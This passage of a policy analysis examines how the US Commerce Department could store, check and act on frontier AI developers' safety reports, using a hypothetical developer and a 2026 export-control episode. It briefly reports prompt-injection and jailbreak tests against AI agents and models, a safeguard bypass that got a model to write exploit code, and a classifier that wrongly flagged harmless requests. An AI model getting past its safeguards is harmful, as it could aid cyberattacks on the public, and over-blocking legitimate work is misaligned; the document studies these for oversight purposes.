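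BIS could also have left the most sensitive documents with the companies. Section 705 lets the government inspect records and premises, so an official could have read Larkspur's security plan at its office and taken away only a short assessment. A thief who later broke into BIS would have found much less. But the official could not have compared the plan side by side with a rival's. If researchers had discovered a new way to steal model weights, BIS would have had to contact or visit up to 15 companies to learn which were vulnerable, instead of searching its own files.

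On-site reading would also have let a company change a document between visits. BIS could have detected a change by keeping a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code calculated from its contents that changes if anyone edits them. On the next visit, the official could have recalculated the hash to check that the document was the same. A thief could not have reconstructed a long security plan from its hash. Section 705 also lets the government require companies to keep records, so BIS could have ordered Larkspur to preserve the original.

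Collecting less information would have reduced the damage from any breach. But officials cannot always predict which details they will need. CISA had no authority to collect contact details for the people whose names chemical facilities had submitted for terrorism checks, so after the breach it had to ask the facilities to warn them. Collecting a small amount of extra information can be worth the risk if it helps an agency respond to an emergency.

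The proposed rule would have made old reports harder to delete. It let companies report only additions and changes since their last report, so BIS would have needed the earlier reports to understand the latest one. BIS could have asked for a complete new version once a year and then deleted the old ones, but this would have meant some extra work for the companies. Unless officials had kept a brief summary, they could no longer have checked for slow changes over several years. BIS would also have needed a records schedule approved by the National Archives before destroying anything.

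### One finding at three levels of detail

BIS could have collected red-team results while reducing the risk from them. METR had suggested asking for human uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without an AI model. It also suggested asking about the participants' experience, how much time they had, and whether testers had used a model trained not to refuse harmful requests. Suppose Larkspur had run such a study. The table shows how it could have reported the same hypothetical result with more or less detail.

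| Level | What Larkspur would write | Use to an official | Use to a thief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | "The model gave non-experts substantial help with biological weapons planning questions. Our safeguards removed most of it." | Shows that BIS should ask more | Identifies a model worth stealing |
| Results and method | "We tested 60 people without biology training, in three groups of 20, for eight hours each. The average score was 31% with internet access alone, 52% with a version of the model that does not refuse, and 35% with the safeguarded version." | Allows questions about the size and design of the study and comparison with other developers | Shows that the model is much more helpful without its safeguards |
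| Full record | The text above, with the questions, the model's answers, the scoring guide and any prompts that got past the safeguards | Allows an expert to check the scoring or repeat the test | Could provide dangerous information and a way to get more |

The summary would have been the safest version to store, but an official could not have told from it what "substantial" or "most" meant. The middle version gives figures for both. The model raised the average score by 21 percentage points without safeguards and by four with them, so the safeguards removed about 80% of the measured help. A thief could have learned from the same figures that stealing the weights was better than using the public version.

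For most purposes, BIS could have kept the middle version in an isolated system and left the full record at Larkspur. If the scores looked doubtful, a qualified expert could have inspected the full record there. In an emergency, this arrangement might have delayed BIS by a day or more, so BIS would have needed to arrange access in advance and know whom to call at Larkspur outside office hours.

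## Whether officials could judge what a report said

Someone in the government would have had to read Larkspur's biology study and decide whether its figures were worrying. That involved four jobs, and no office had the skills for all of them.

| Job | Question about Larkspur | Skill needed | Who had it in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check that the report is complete | Has it answered every question about its model weights? | Running surveys | BIS |
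| Check that it is true | Did the training run use as much computing power as it stated? | Auditing, some knowledge of computer hardware | BIS, in part |
| Understand the test results | Does a score of 35% mean that the safeguards work? | Machine learning, statistics, designing experiments | AISI |
| Decide whether the risk is serious | Would that much help let someone make a weapon? | Biology, intelligence, security policy | The Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies |

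A report could pass the checks for completeness and accuracy and still be useless for judging danger. For example, a company that had run no tests could truthfully have reported that it had no results.

### What BIS's survey staff knew

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had long run its industrial surveys through its Office of Technology Evaluation. The office's *Industrial Base Assessments*, a web page archived in 2020, describes surveys about employment, finances, production, research and export controls. Other agencies usually request these surveys, and BIS sometimes adds a few unusual questions to suit the requesting agency's needs. That agency can normally help interpret the answers. The AI survey came instead from a presidential order, which did not give BIS a technical partner.

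Studying even familiar industries took the Bureau of Industry and Security a lot of work. In its fiscal 2019 budget request, it estimated that two studies, on steel and aluminum, had taken more than 25,000 hours, or about 12 years of one employee's full-time work. It asked for 17 more positions, plus contractors for specialized industries, because it expected to do eight to ten more studies a year.

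The survey program may have been shrinking by 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2025 Congressional Budget Submission* (2024), dated two months after the AI survey went out, lists a "Defense Production Act (DPA) Industrial Studies Reduction" among its program changes. There is no known public figure for how many employees worked on the AI survey.

BIS has since asked for much more money, but mainly to catch people who break export rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) requests $303 million and 830 positions for the whole bureau, including $106 million and 226 positions to expand enforcement. The bureau requested $450 million and 1,077 positions for the following year, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*. That request includes 290 more enforcement agents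 and 38 specialized engineers, who would help decide export licenses and testify in criminal cases. Such engineers could help check a report about a computing cluster, but checking a biology test would require different experts.

### Checking a report against a company's records

BIS could have checked whether a report was true by using its section 705(a) powers to inspect a company's records, premises and property and to take sworn testimony. Some checks would have needed only arithmetic. Larkspur's run of 2 × 10^26 operations should have taken its cluster about 58 days. If the cluster's logs showed 100 days of work at the same speed, the machines had performed about 3.5 × 10^26 operations. Larkspur might have had an innocent explanation, such as a failed first attempt that it had not counted, but the official would have known to ask about the difference.

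Sworn testimony would have been most useful for finding omissions. If Larkspur had run its biology test five times and reported only the most reassuring result, every figure in its report could still have been accurate. An official could have discovered the other four runs by demanding a list of all test runs or by questioning the engineer who ran them. But the official would have needed to know that developers often test several versions of a model and that the results can differ widely.

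The powers also had legal limits. The Act requires officials to define the scope and purpose of an inspection before they begin. If Larkspur had refused entry, officials would probably have needed a warrant, because the Supreme Court held in *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978) that the government generally needs one to inspect business premises without consent.

It is also unclear whether officials could have tested the model themselves. Section 705(a) does not mention experiments. The government could have argued that a model is the company's property and that asking it questions counts as inspecting it. Larkspur could have replied that Congress meant officials to inspect things that already exist, not to use the company's computers to produce new evidence. No court is known to have decided the point, and BIS is not known to have inspected any developer to check a report.

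### The timetable in the proposed rule

The proposed rule would have given officials regular information, but sometimes too late to examine a training run before it ended. If Larkspur had first made plans for a run on 16 April, the day after a notification date, it would not have had to tell BIS until 15 July, 90 days later. A 58-day run that began on 1 May would have finished on 28 June, before Larkspur had to report it. Companies usually plan their largest runs months ahead, so the delay would mostly have affected runs planned or changed at short notice.

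Learning the details would have taken longer. The rule set deadlines for companies but none for BIS to send its questions or review the answers. The table is based on the assumption that BIS took two weeks to send the questions and one week for each later step.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 15 April | Larkspur notifies BIS of a planned run |
| 29 April | BIS sends detailed questions |
| 29 May | Answers due, after 30 days |
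| 5 June | BIS returns the answers as incomplete |
| 19 June | Revised answers due, after 14 days |
| 26 June | BIS asks for clarification |
| 3 July | Reply due, after seven days |
| 15 July | Next quarterly notification due |

In this example BIS would have had a full set of answers 79 days after the notification and 12 days before the next one. If the revision had still been incomplete, BIS would have asked for another, and Larkspur would have had another 14 days to supply it. Larkspur could also have requested more time to answer the clarifying questions.

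All companies would have had the same four deadlines each year for notifying BIS, so a small team could have received up to 15 sets of answers at about the same time. BIS could have spread out the work by sending its questions on different days, but the companies it asked last would have answered later.

The deadlines were short for checking how a company had tested a model, though they might still have been reasonable for checking whether it had filled in a form. Seven days is enough to find a missing figure in a test log, but probably not to repeat an experiment that BIS thought was flawed.

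The burden estimate also suggests that BIS expected companies to describe existing tests rather than run new ones. The estimate was 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours for each of 15 companies and 83 a quarter. The 60 participants in Larkspur's biology study would have spent a total of 480 hours on it, more than one company's estimated reporting time for a whole year.

That estimate excludes BIS's own staff time. If officials had spent as long reading the answers as companies spent writing them, BIS would have needed nearly three full-time employees, and more for inspections and interviews.

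### Why test results were hard to compare

Companies had to report whatever relevant tests they had run, so BIS could have received 15 sets of results from 15 different tests. Under the 2023 order, NIST's guidance was eventually supposed to provide a more consistent approach. The text of the proposed rule did not mention that guidance or require any particular test.

Suppose Tamarack, another invented developer, had reported that its model refused 98% of harmful biology requests. Larkspur's study measured how much its model helped people trying to do a task. Officials could not have converted either result into the other, because Tamarack's model might have given excellent help on the few requests it answered, while Larkspur's might have answered many requests badly.

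Even Tamarack's 98% would have been less reassuring than it looked, because a determined person can ask again in different words. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would have been 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. Real attempts are not fully independent, but a specialist would still have asked how many attempts the testers had made.

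Larkspur's result needed similar care. If the scores within each of the study's groups of 20 had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 20 percentage points, the standard error of the difference between two groups' average scores would have been 20 × √(1/20 + 1/20), or about 6.3 points. The 95% margin of error would then have been about 13 points either way.

The version without safeguards had raised scores by 21 points, so its true effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 8 to 34 points. The safeguarded version had raised them by four, so its effect could have been anything from no help to 17 points. The study would have been good evidence that the underlying model was dangerous, but weak evidence that the safeguards worked. An official who read only the averages could easily have missed how uncertain the second finding was.

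Results also depend on how hard the testers try. In January 2025 AISI published experiments with an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. AISI's testers hid malicious instructions in material the agent would read while doing a task. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new attack they devised succeeded 81% of the time. A company that had used only the older attacks could have truthfully reported an 11% success rate to BIS.

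The software around a model also affects how well it does on a test. IFP, a Washington think tank, points out that evaluators often have to try different setups to find the best a model can do. They may also have to read hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning to learn whether it failed because the task was too hard or because the question was flawed. A one-line score would not have shown officials any of this work.

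Since 2024, companies' test results have become harder to compare because of AI agents, which carry out long series of actions. In the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published in November 2026, AI researcher Sayash Kapoor gave the example of an agent booking a flight. Older tests checked only whether the agent had booked the right flight, so they could miss a serious mistake it made along the way. Two companies could report the same success rate even if only one had looked for such mistakes.

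A common test would have made the reports easier to compare, but companies could have trained their models to do well on it without making them safer, and an outdated test could have missed new dangers. A better first step would have been a common form for describing tests. BIS could have required every company to state which version of the model it tested, whether that version could refuse requests, who the testers were, how many attempts they made, and how widely the results varied. Companies could then have kept their own tests, and an expert could have seen which results were comparable.

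### What AISI could add

The US AI Safety Institute (AISI) had the skills to examine the details in a company's report. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. AISI and its British counterpart then tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and published results for both before the end of the year. Direct access let the testers look for problems that a company had missed or left out of its report.

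But the agreements were voluntary and covered only two companies. The Congressional Research Service notes that they did not provide for public transparency about the testing. BIS's reporting duty was compulsory and could have covered every developer above the thresholds, including those that did not want AISI to test their models. It also applied while a company was still planning a model, before there was anything to test.

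The two arrangements would have worked well together. AISI could have learned from a notification when to expect a new model and what its developer was worried about. It could then have repeated the most important tests if the developer had signed an agreement, or helped BIS write follow-up questions if the developer had not.

It is not known whether AISI staff read any company's report. No known public document shows that they did, and AISI could have published its tests of Claude and o1 without seeing a report.

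AISI would also have had few people to spare. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, it received $10 million in fiscal 2024. IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, before allowances for overheads, contractors and computing. With those included, $10 million would pay for about 22 people, who would also have had to write guidance, do research and work with other governments. This is a rough estimate of how many people AISI could afford, not a count of its staff.

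AISI could not have decided on its own whether a biology result was serious, because that depends on things a model test does not measure, such as which step in making a weapon is hardest, who might try to make one, and whether they could get the same help elsewhere. In November 2024 AISI set up a taskforce on national security testing with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the National Institutes of Health. The taskforce would have been a natural place to discuss Larkspur's study, but it began only two months before Trump revoked the order.

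### Federal skill since the order ended

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned AISI into CAISI. The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* called the new center "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". In March 2026, NIST (2026) listed the center's priorities as spreading the use of American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment and protecting American AI from adversaries. The center still tested models, but finding dangers in American ones was no longer its most prominent purpose.

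CAISI's published work shows that its staff could evaluate models to a high standard. In September 2025 it compared several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Because CAISI used the same technique on all the models, its results were much easier to compare than figures from each company's own tests would have been.

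The record on the newest American models is less clear. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026, says that CAISI is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, but that OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents for their latest models credited Britain's institute with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with finding none. CAISI may have given the companies findings that they did not publish, but outsiders have little evidence that its testing made those models safer.

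Funding explains part of the difference. CAISI again received $10 million a year for fiscal 2025 and 2026, and a separate $10 million loan spread over the two years raised its funds to about $15 million a year. Transformer reported that the British institute had almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff.

The White House requested $27 million for CAISI for fiscal 2027. IFP estimated that the center needed at least $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the administration's AI plan, or about $26 million for a minimal version. FedScoop reported that a House bill would provide $20 million a year, although its sponsor, Representative Obernolte, thought the center would eventually need closer to $100 million.

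More money would not immediately solve the hiring problem. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress that the experts CAISI needs can easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted to bring them in for "tours of duty", and NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* offers guest researcher posts as well as federal jobs. These arrangements bring current knowledge into government quickly, but a tester who stays for a year may leave just after learning how to compare the companies' reports.

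CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that NIST's director would run the center in the meantime. In November the center, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, still had no permanent leader, according to the Associated Press.

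CAISI's current skill has become harder to judge because the center no longer publishes its assessments. In June 2026, administration officials told it to stop publishing them while they carried out a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI continued to test models for the government. Secrecy may protect dangerous details, but it also prevents outside researchers from finding mistakes in the center's methods.

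### Whether reports are useful without testing

Some people would say reports are useless to an agency that cannot test models. The company chooses the tests, runs them and decides how to describe the results. If it reports that its model failed every dangerous task, officials cannot tell whether the model is harmless or the testers were unskilled. The error can be large, since the same agent in AISI's experiments looked fairly secure or very insecure depending on the attack. A reassuring report could therefore be worse than none, because it might persuade officials not to look further. The government would also have to protect sensitive files in return for claims it could not check.

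The case for collecting reports anyway is that officials lack information about advanced models. IFP argues that competition keeps much of the knowledge about these models inside companies, and that officials receive infrequent and sanitized briefings. That makes it hard for an agency to decide which tests to build or which experts to hire. If several developers had reported that their models were getting better at finding software flaws, BIS would have had a reason to look for security specialists before the next models came out. The reports would also have given it evidence to show Congress when it asked for funding.

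Much of a report would have been useful without any model testing. An official can use ordinary records and inspections to check who holds a model's weights, where a large cluster is, or whether a company has encrypted its files. These facts would have helped BIS understand the industry even if nobody there could interpret a model's score on a biology test.

How much officials could trust a test result depended largely on whether it was alarming or reassuring. A company has little reason to invent a finding that its own model is dangerous, so officials could have treated an alarming result as a serious warning even if they could not repeat the test. They would still have needed an expert to judge how serious the problem was, since an overcautious company might have reported a trivial one. A reassuring result deserved much less trust unless the company had described its methods well or an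 independent tester had confirmed it.

The argument for learning from reports also depends on someone with technical knowledge reading them. If BIS had only checked the forms for blanks and filed them, it would have learned little about what to test. It could have avoided this by employing a few specialists, without building a second AISI. With 60 sets of answers a year, one specialist working 1,800 hours could have spent 30 hours on each, enough to read it closely and write good follow-up questions but not to test the model. With two more specialists, BIS could have inspected records when an answer looked wrong and asked AISI for help with the most worrying cases.

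## What the government could do about a report

Suppose biologists at the Energy Department had read Larkspur's study in the summer of 2024 and concluded that its model gave amateurs real help with biological weapons. Larkspur planned to release the model in eight weeks, with safeguards that might not work, and its survey answer also mentioned a larger training run in the autumn. The 2023 order gave the Commerce Department no power to delay the release or the training run, and the proposed rule would not have added any. Officials would have had to find that power in another law or persuade Larkspur to wait.

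### No power to approve or stop a model

Section 4.2 directed the Commerce Department only to make American developers provide information. The White House stated a broader purpose, to "ensure and verify the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", but companies only had to describe whatever safety measures they had taken. A company that had taken none could have complied by saying so. The order set no minimum level of security for model weights and did not define an unacceptable test result.

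In section 4.4 of the order, the President told the Secretary of Homeland Security, as part of the assessment of weapons risks, to recommend ways of "regulating or overseeing" the training, deployment, publication or use of models that might pose such risks. He would have had little need for those recommendations if section 4.2 had already let Commerce regulate the models.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a rule that did not require a company to wait for a reply after notifying BIS of its plans. Larkspur could have sent its notification on 15 April and started training on 16 April. BIS could have kept demanding revisions until Larkspur's answers were complete, but the company could have continued training in the meantime.

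Congress has written stronger notification laws. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and then generally wait 30 days, which gives it time to sue before the merger closes. Section 721 of the Defense Production Act lets the President suspend or prohibit a foreign investment that threatens national security. Section 705 of the same act, on which the reporting duty rested, contains no similar power.

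### Penalties for not reporting

The government could compel a company to report. If Larkspur had ignored the survey, BIS could have issued a subpoena and asked a federal court to order compliance. If Larkspur had then defied the court, a judge could have held it in contempt and imposed fines that grew every day. Willful refusal was also a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both, the same penalty as for leaking a survey answer. The general sentencing statute probably raises the maximum fine for a company to $200,000, which is still tiny compared with the cost of training a frontier model. The prison term and the threat of contempt were more serious deterrents than the fine.

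Lying was riskier than refusing to answer, because a separate federal law, 18 U.S.C. 1001, makes it a crime to knowingly and willfully give the government materially false information. The maximum prison term is five years.

A company that refused to answer might have had a technical defense. Federal paperwork law bars penalties for ignoring government questions that do not display a valid control number from the White House budget office. BIS planned to use the number it already had for its industrial surveys. The company could have argued that the budget office had approved questions about production and employment but had never considered questions about bioweapons.

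None of these penalties depended on how dangerous the model was. Larkspur would have met its obligation by reporting its biology result fully and truthfully.

### What BIS planned to do with the information

The notice of the proposed rule named several decisions that the reports would inform:

- whether the government should stimulate the development of dual-use foundation models, or support particular types;
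- how far defense suppliers could use certain models, and whether the government needed to act to make the resulting products safe and reliable;
- which models were secure enough to go into products essential to national defense;
- whether the government should invest in countering dangerous capabilities or in preventing the theft and misuse of models.

These are mostly decisions about what technology the government buys or funds. The last one comes closest to Larkspur's case, but even there BIS wrote about "investments in the defense industrial base". The government might have paid for faster vaccine production, for example, or for better tools to screen orders of synthetic DNA. The notice did not propose limiting who could use a dangerous model.

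The third use is also in tension with the promise on BIS's survey page that a company's answers would not affect its eligibility for government funding. If officials had used Larkspur's security plan to decide that its model was unsuitable for military aircraft, Larkspur could have lost sales to defense suppliers. BIS might have replied that sales are not funding, but a company reading the promise could easily have expected more protection.

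### Powers the government had under other laws

The table shows what other powers would have required and how far each could have reached in Larkspur's case.

| Power | Finding needed | Could the report supply it? | Effect on training or release in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority orders and allocation, Title I of the Defense Production Act | The action promotes national defense; further findings are needed to control the civilian market | In part | Could delay training by using the same computers |
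| Funding, Title III of the Act | National defense needs a product or capacity that requires government support | In part | None, unless the company accepts conditions |
| Export controls | The export creates a national security or weapons risk | Often | Indirect, through foreign users and employees |
| Emergency economic powers | An unusual threat with a substantial foreign source, and a declared emergency | Rarely by itself | Little, unless a foreign interest is involved |
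| Procurement | The product does not meet the government's needs | Yes | None on sales to other customers |
| Persuasion | None | Yes | Whatever the company agrees to |

Under Title I, the government can require a company to accept certain contracts and complete them before its other work. BIS itself runs the system for most industrial priority orders. The Energy Department might have ordered Larkspur to use half its computing cluster for defensive biology research, which would have extended the company's 58-day training run to 116 days. But officials would have needed real work for the computers to do. If they had ordered useless calculations, Larkspur could have argued that they were using a procurement power to impose a ban.

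Title I also lets the President allocate materials, services and facilities. An ambitious government lawyer might have argued that this authority covered directing computing power away from a dangerous training run. But to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the President must find that it is "scarce and critical" and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption. The Congressional Research Service describes these findings as conditions on Title I generally, although the Act's text applies them only to control of the civilian market. Larkspur's biology result would not have shown that anything was scarce. Its report on its computing cluster might have helped show a shortage of chips, but that would have been a poor reason to ban a model.

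The House bill that would extend the Act to 2031 would also limit priority orders to declared national emergencies, declared natural disasters and public health emergencies. If Congress passes it, a worrying test result would not by itself justify such an order.

Title III offers loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies, so it suits BIS's stated plans better. Larkspur's result could have helped justify paying for vaccines or screening tools, but officials would also have needed evidence of why private suppliers were not meeting the need. The President must personally make the determination required for purchases and subsidies. Spending more than $50 million on one industrial shortfall ordinarily takes an act of Congress. Little of this could have happened in the eight weeks before Larkspur's release. The government could have offered Larkspur money for better safeguards on condition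 that it delayed the release, but the company could have declined.

### Controlling exports and foreign dealings

Export controls gave BIS more power over a company that did not want to cooperate. In 2024 the export control list did not include model weights. The Biden administration added the weights of the most advanced models in January 2025, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule. BIS removed the control in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

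BIS can also act without adding an item to the list. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the Commerce Department can inform a company by private letter that it needs a license for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has regularly used these "is informed" letters to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Larkspur's study would have been relevant evidence for a letter under the section of the department's regulations on biological weapons. Sending the letter would not have breached section 705(d) either, because it would have gone only to the company that wrote the report.

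A letter could have required Larkspur to get a license before sending its weights abroad. Under the "deemed export" rule, it could also have restricted foreign employees' access to the weights inside the United States. That might have slowed the autumn training run if those employees were essential to it, but the remaining staff could have continued. The rule would not have covered an American amateur asking the model for help from home. This is a serious gap, because the biology study might have been about exactly this kind of user.

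The regulations also exempt published software. Larkspur could have claimed this exemption if it had put its weights online for anyone to download. Export controls were therefore least certain to apply to this kind of release, which is also the hardest to reverse. A company can cut off access to a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall downloaded copies.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a President who has declared an emergency over an unusual threat from abroad restrict dealings in which foreigners have an interest. In the 2023 order, the White House used the Act only for rules on cloud companies with foreign customers, relying on an existing emergency over foreign cyberattacks. Section 4.2 did not extend those powers to reports from American developers.

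If intelligence had shown that a particular foreign group wanted to use Larkspur's model for a weapon, sanctions might have blocked its access. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the emergency powers law forbids controls on "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. Larkspur's report would have shown what the model could do, but officials would have needed separate evidence about who wanted to use it. The law would have been even harder to apply to an American company training a model on its own computers.

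### Buying and persuading

The government can refuse to buy a product or make safety a condition of the contract. In June 2026, for example, President Trump signed a memorandum telling national security agencies to ensure that the AI systems they adopt are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. A similar requirement could have pushed Larkspur to improve its safeguards if it wanted government customers, but the company could still have sold the same model to everyone else.

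A government can also use procurement as a much harsher threat. In February 2026 the Department of War designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considered the designation legally dubious, and Anthropic was still challenging it in court in June. The designation did not stop the company from releasing two powerful new models that month.

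Persuasion would have been the quickest option in Larkspur's case. An official could have called the company, pointed out that its study had only 20 people in each group, and asked it to delay the release until it had tested the safeguards on more people. Larkspur might have agreed, since nobody there would have wanted its product to help with an attack. The official would not have needed a legal finding, but he or she could not have done much if Larkspur refused.

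### The suspension of Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the Trump administration responded to a company's refusal with export controls. The result was much broader than the letter required.

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, to a smaller group of customers. Shortly afterward, on 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign national, even one inside the United States, could have access to either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the requirement also covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

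The government thus acted through an "is informed" letter, and Americans lost access because of how Anthropic had to comply. The company had strong reasons to be careful, since a willful breach of the export control law can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison, far more than the penalties for ignoring a BIS survey. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of export controls to regulate a particular frontier model for national security.

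The concern began when Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They used it to get the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 Worldwide As US Lifts Export Controls*. Amazon had invested in Anthropic and supplied it with computing power. There is no known account of officials acting on a compulsory report from Anthropic.

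Before the letter, officials had tried persuasion. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) cites David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, who said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that Anthropic had refused. Sacks described the vulnerability as serious enough to help someone operate a cyber weapon. Anthropic said the demonstration it had seen revealed only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

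It is unclear how far the government checked the claim itself. At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who runs BIS, said the decision was based on "our evaluation of the risks". When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. According to S&P Global (2026), he also said that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and that no such review was required. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review license applications, so the government can impose a license requirement with less consultation than it uses to decide on an application.

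The restrictions lasted 18 days. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). On 30 June, he withdrew the license requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in a letter quoted in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cybersecurity News, 2026). Anthropic began restoring public access to Fable 5 on 1 July. Lutnick said the government had spent the previous two weeks working with the company to bring Fable into "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026).

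Anthropic had added a classifier, a program that detects dangerous requests, which it said blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledges in *Redeploying Fable 5* that the classifier also wrongly flagged harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the intervention may have fixed a real weakness, but it is harder to see why the old safeguards justified cutting off every foreign user.

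### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

The letter's legal basis was uncertain. It cited a regulation on military intelligence users in certain countries, although the letter applied to foreign nationals from every country. It also cited a provision of the export control law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Neither makes clear whether someone who asks a model a question has received an export.

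Harvard Law Review argues that this is doubtful for foreign users inside the United States. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, and a Fable 5 user sees only the model's answers, not its weights or code. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not enough. The rule also excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

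The government could answer that users can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself had accused Chinese companies of doing this. The government could also argue that some answers are themselves controlled technology, such as detailed instructions for making equipment for a cyberattack. Rozenshtein finds this arguable. But it would support a control on particular answers more easily than a license requirement for every use of the model, unless the government showed that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers.

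In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which also suggests doubt about the existing power. BIS had supported the bill, and had earlier issued guidance that providing computing capacity was not an export. In November 2026 BIS issued a rule restricting remote access to advanced chips, which WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes as a significant departure from that guidance. The rule concerns renting computers, so it does not decide whether asking a model a question is an export.

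One company filed a lawsuit over the Anthropic letter on 23 June, a week before Lutnick withdrew it, and no court is known to have ruled on the main question. The export control law exempts BIS's decisions from judicial review under the Administrative Procedure Act, so a challenger would have to argue that the Commerce Department acted outside its legal powers or violated the Constitution. Even a company with a good argument might do better to negotiate, because a popular product can lose many customers while a court considers the case.

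A similar letter to Larkspur would probably have stopped the public release if the company could not separate American users from foreign ones. If Larkspur had sold only to American companies that checked each user's nationality, it could have continued serving them. The letter's effect would have depended more on whether users' nationality could be checked than on how dangerous the model was.

### Executive Order 14409

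Trump had chosen a voluntary approach ten days before the Anthropic letter. Executive Order 14409 directed the National Security Agency and other agencies to create a classified process for measuring how well advanced models perform at cyber tasks. The results would determine which systems counted as "covered frontier models", a term the agencies had until 1 August to define.

Developers could then submit a covered model for the voluntary 30-day review, in which government testers could look for dangerous and useful cyber abilities. The order did not require a license or approval. If testers had found a serious problem on day 25, they could have asked the developer to fix it, but the order would not have stopped the developer from proceeding on day 31.

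The Congressional Research Service noted that major developers might decline to take part, the definition might cover too few models, or the review might be too short to find important risks. The order also relied on existing budgets. For Larkspur, another problem would have been that the criteria concerned cyber abilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at biology might not have qualified for review.

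Classifying the benchmark protects the test questions, but a company that learns its model is covered might not know enough about the test to dispute the result.

The 2023 order required developers to report their plans, but it did not provide for government testing of each model, and developers could ignore any advice officials gave in response. The 2026 order invited government testing but made participation voluntary, so developers could keep their plans private.

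Asked in July what would happen if the next developer did not come forward, Kessler said companies knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A company might therefore come forward because it feared an export control letter, which would make the system less voluntary. This could increase participation, but it would also give officials considerable power over companies without rules stating what counts as an acceptable model. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, objected that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

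### Whether the Defense Production Act could support the reporting duty

Section 705 gave opponents who accused the government of stretching the Act their best textual argument. It lets the President demand information for "the enforcement or the administration" of the Act, and a recurring demand for tests of whether a model can copy itself is hard to connect to anything the Act lets the government do.

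BIS answered that the defense industry had to prepare for enemies who might misuse powerful models. This argument is too broad because almost any dangerous civilian product could require some defensive preparation, so BIS could use the same reasoning to demand regular safety reports from many industries. Opponents could also have cited *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), in which the Supreme Court said that agencies need clear authorization from Congress before they claim certain powers of great economic and political importance.

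The government could have replied that the reporting duty was too modest for that ruling to apply. The duty would have covered few companies, taken them little time and left them free to build what they liked. The Act covers industry studies and also lets the President decide what information is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion". Answers about reliability and security could guide purchases and Title III funding, and a test showing that a model could help make bioweapons could guide spending on defenses.

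This reply is a fairly strong defense of a duty to provide information, but it would not have supported a power to block a model. If BIS had read section 705 as allowing it to stop Larkspur's training run, a court would very likely have rejected that reading. Without that power, the system was weaker but more likely to survive a lawsuit.

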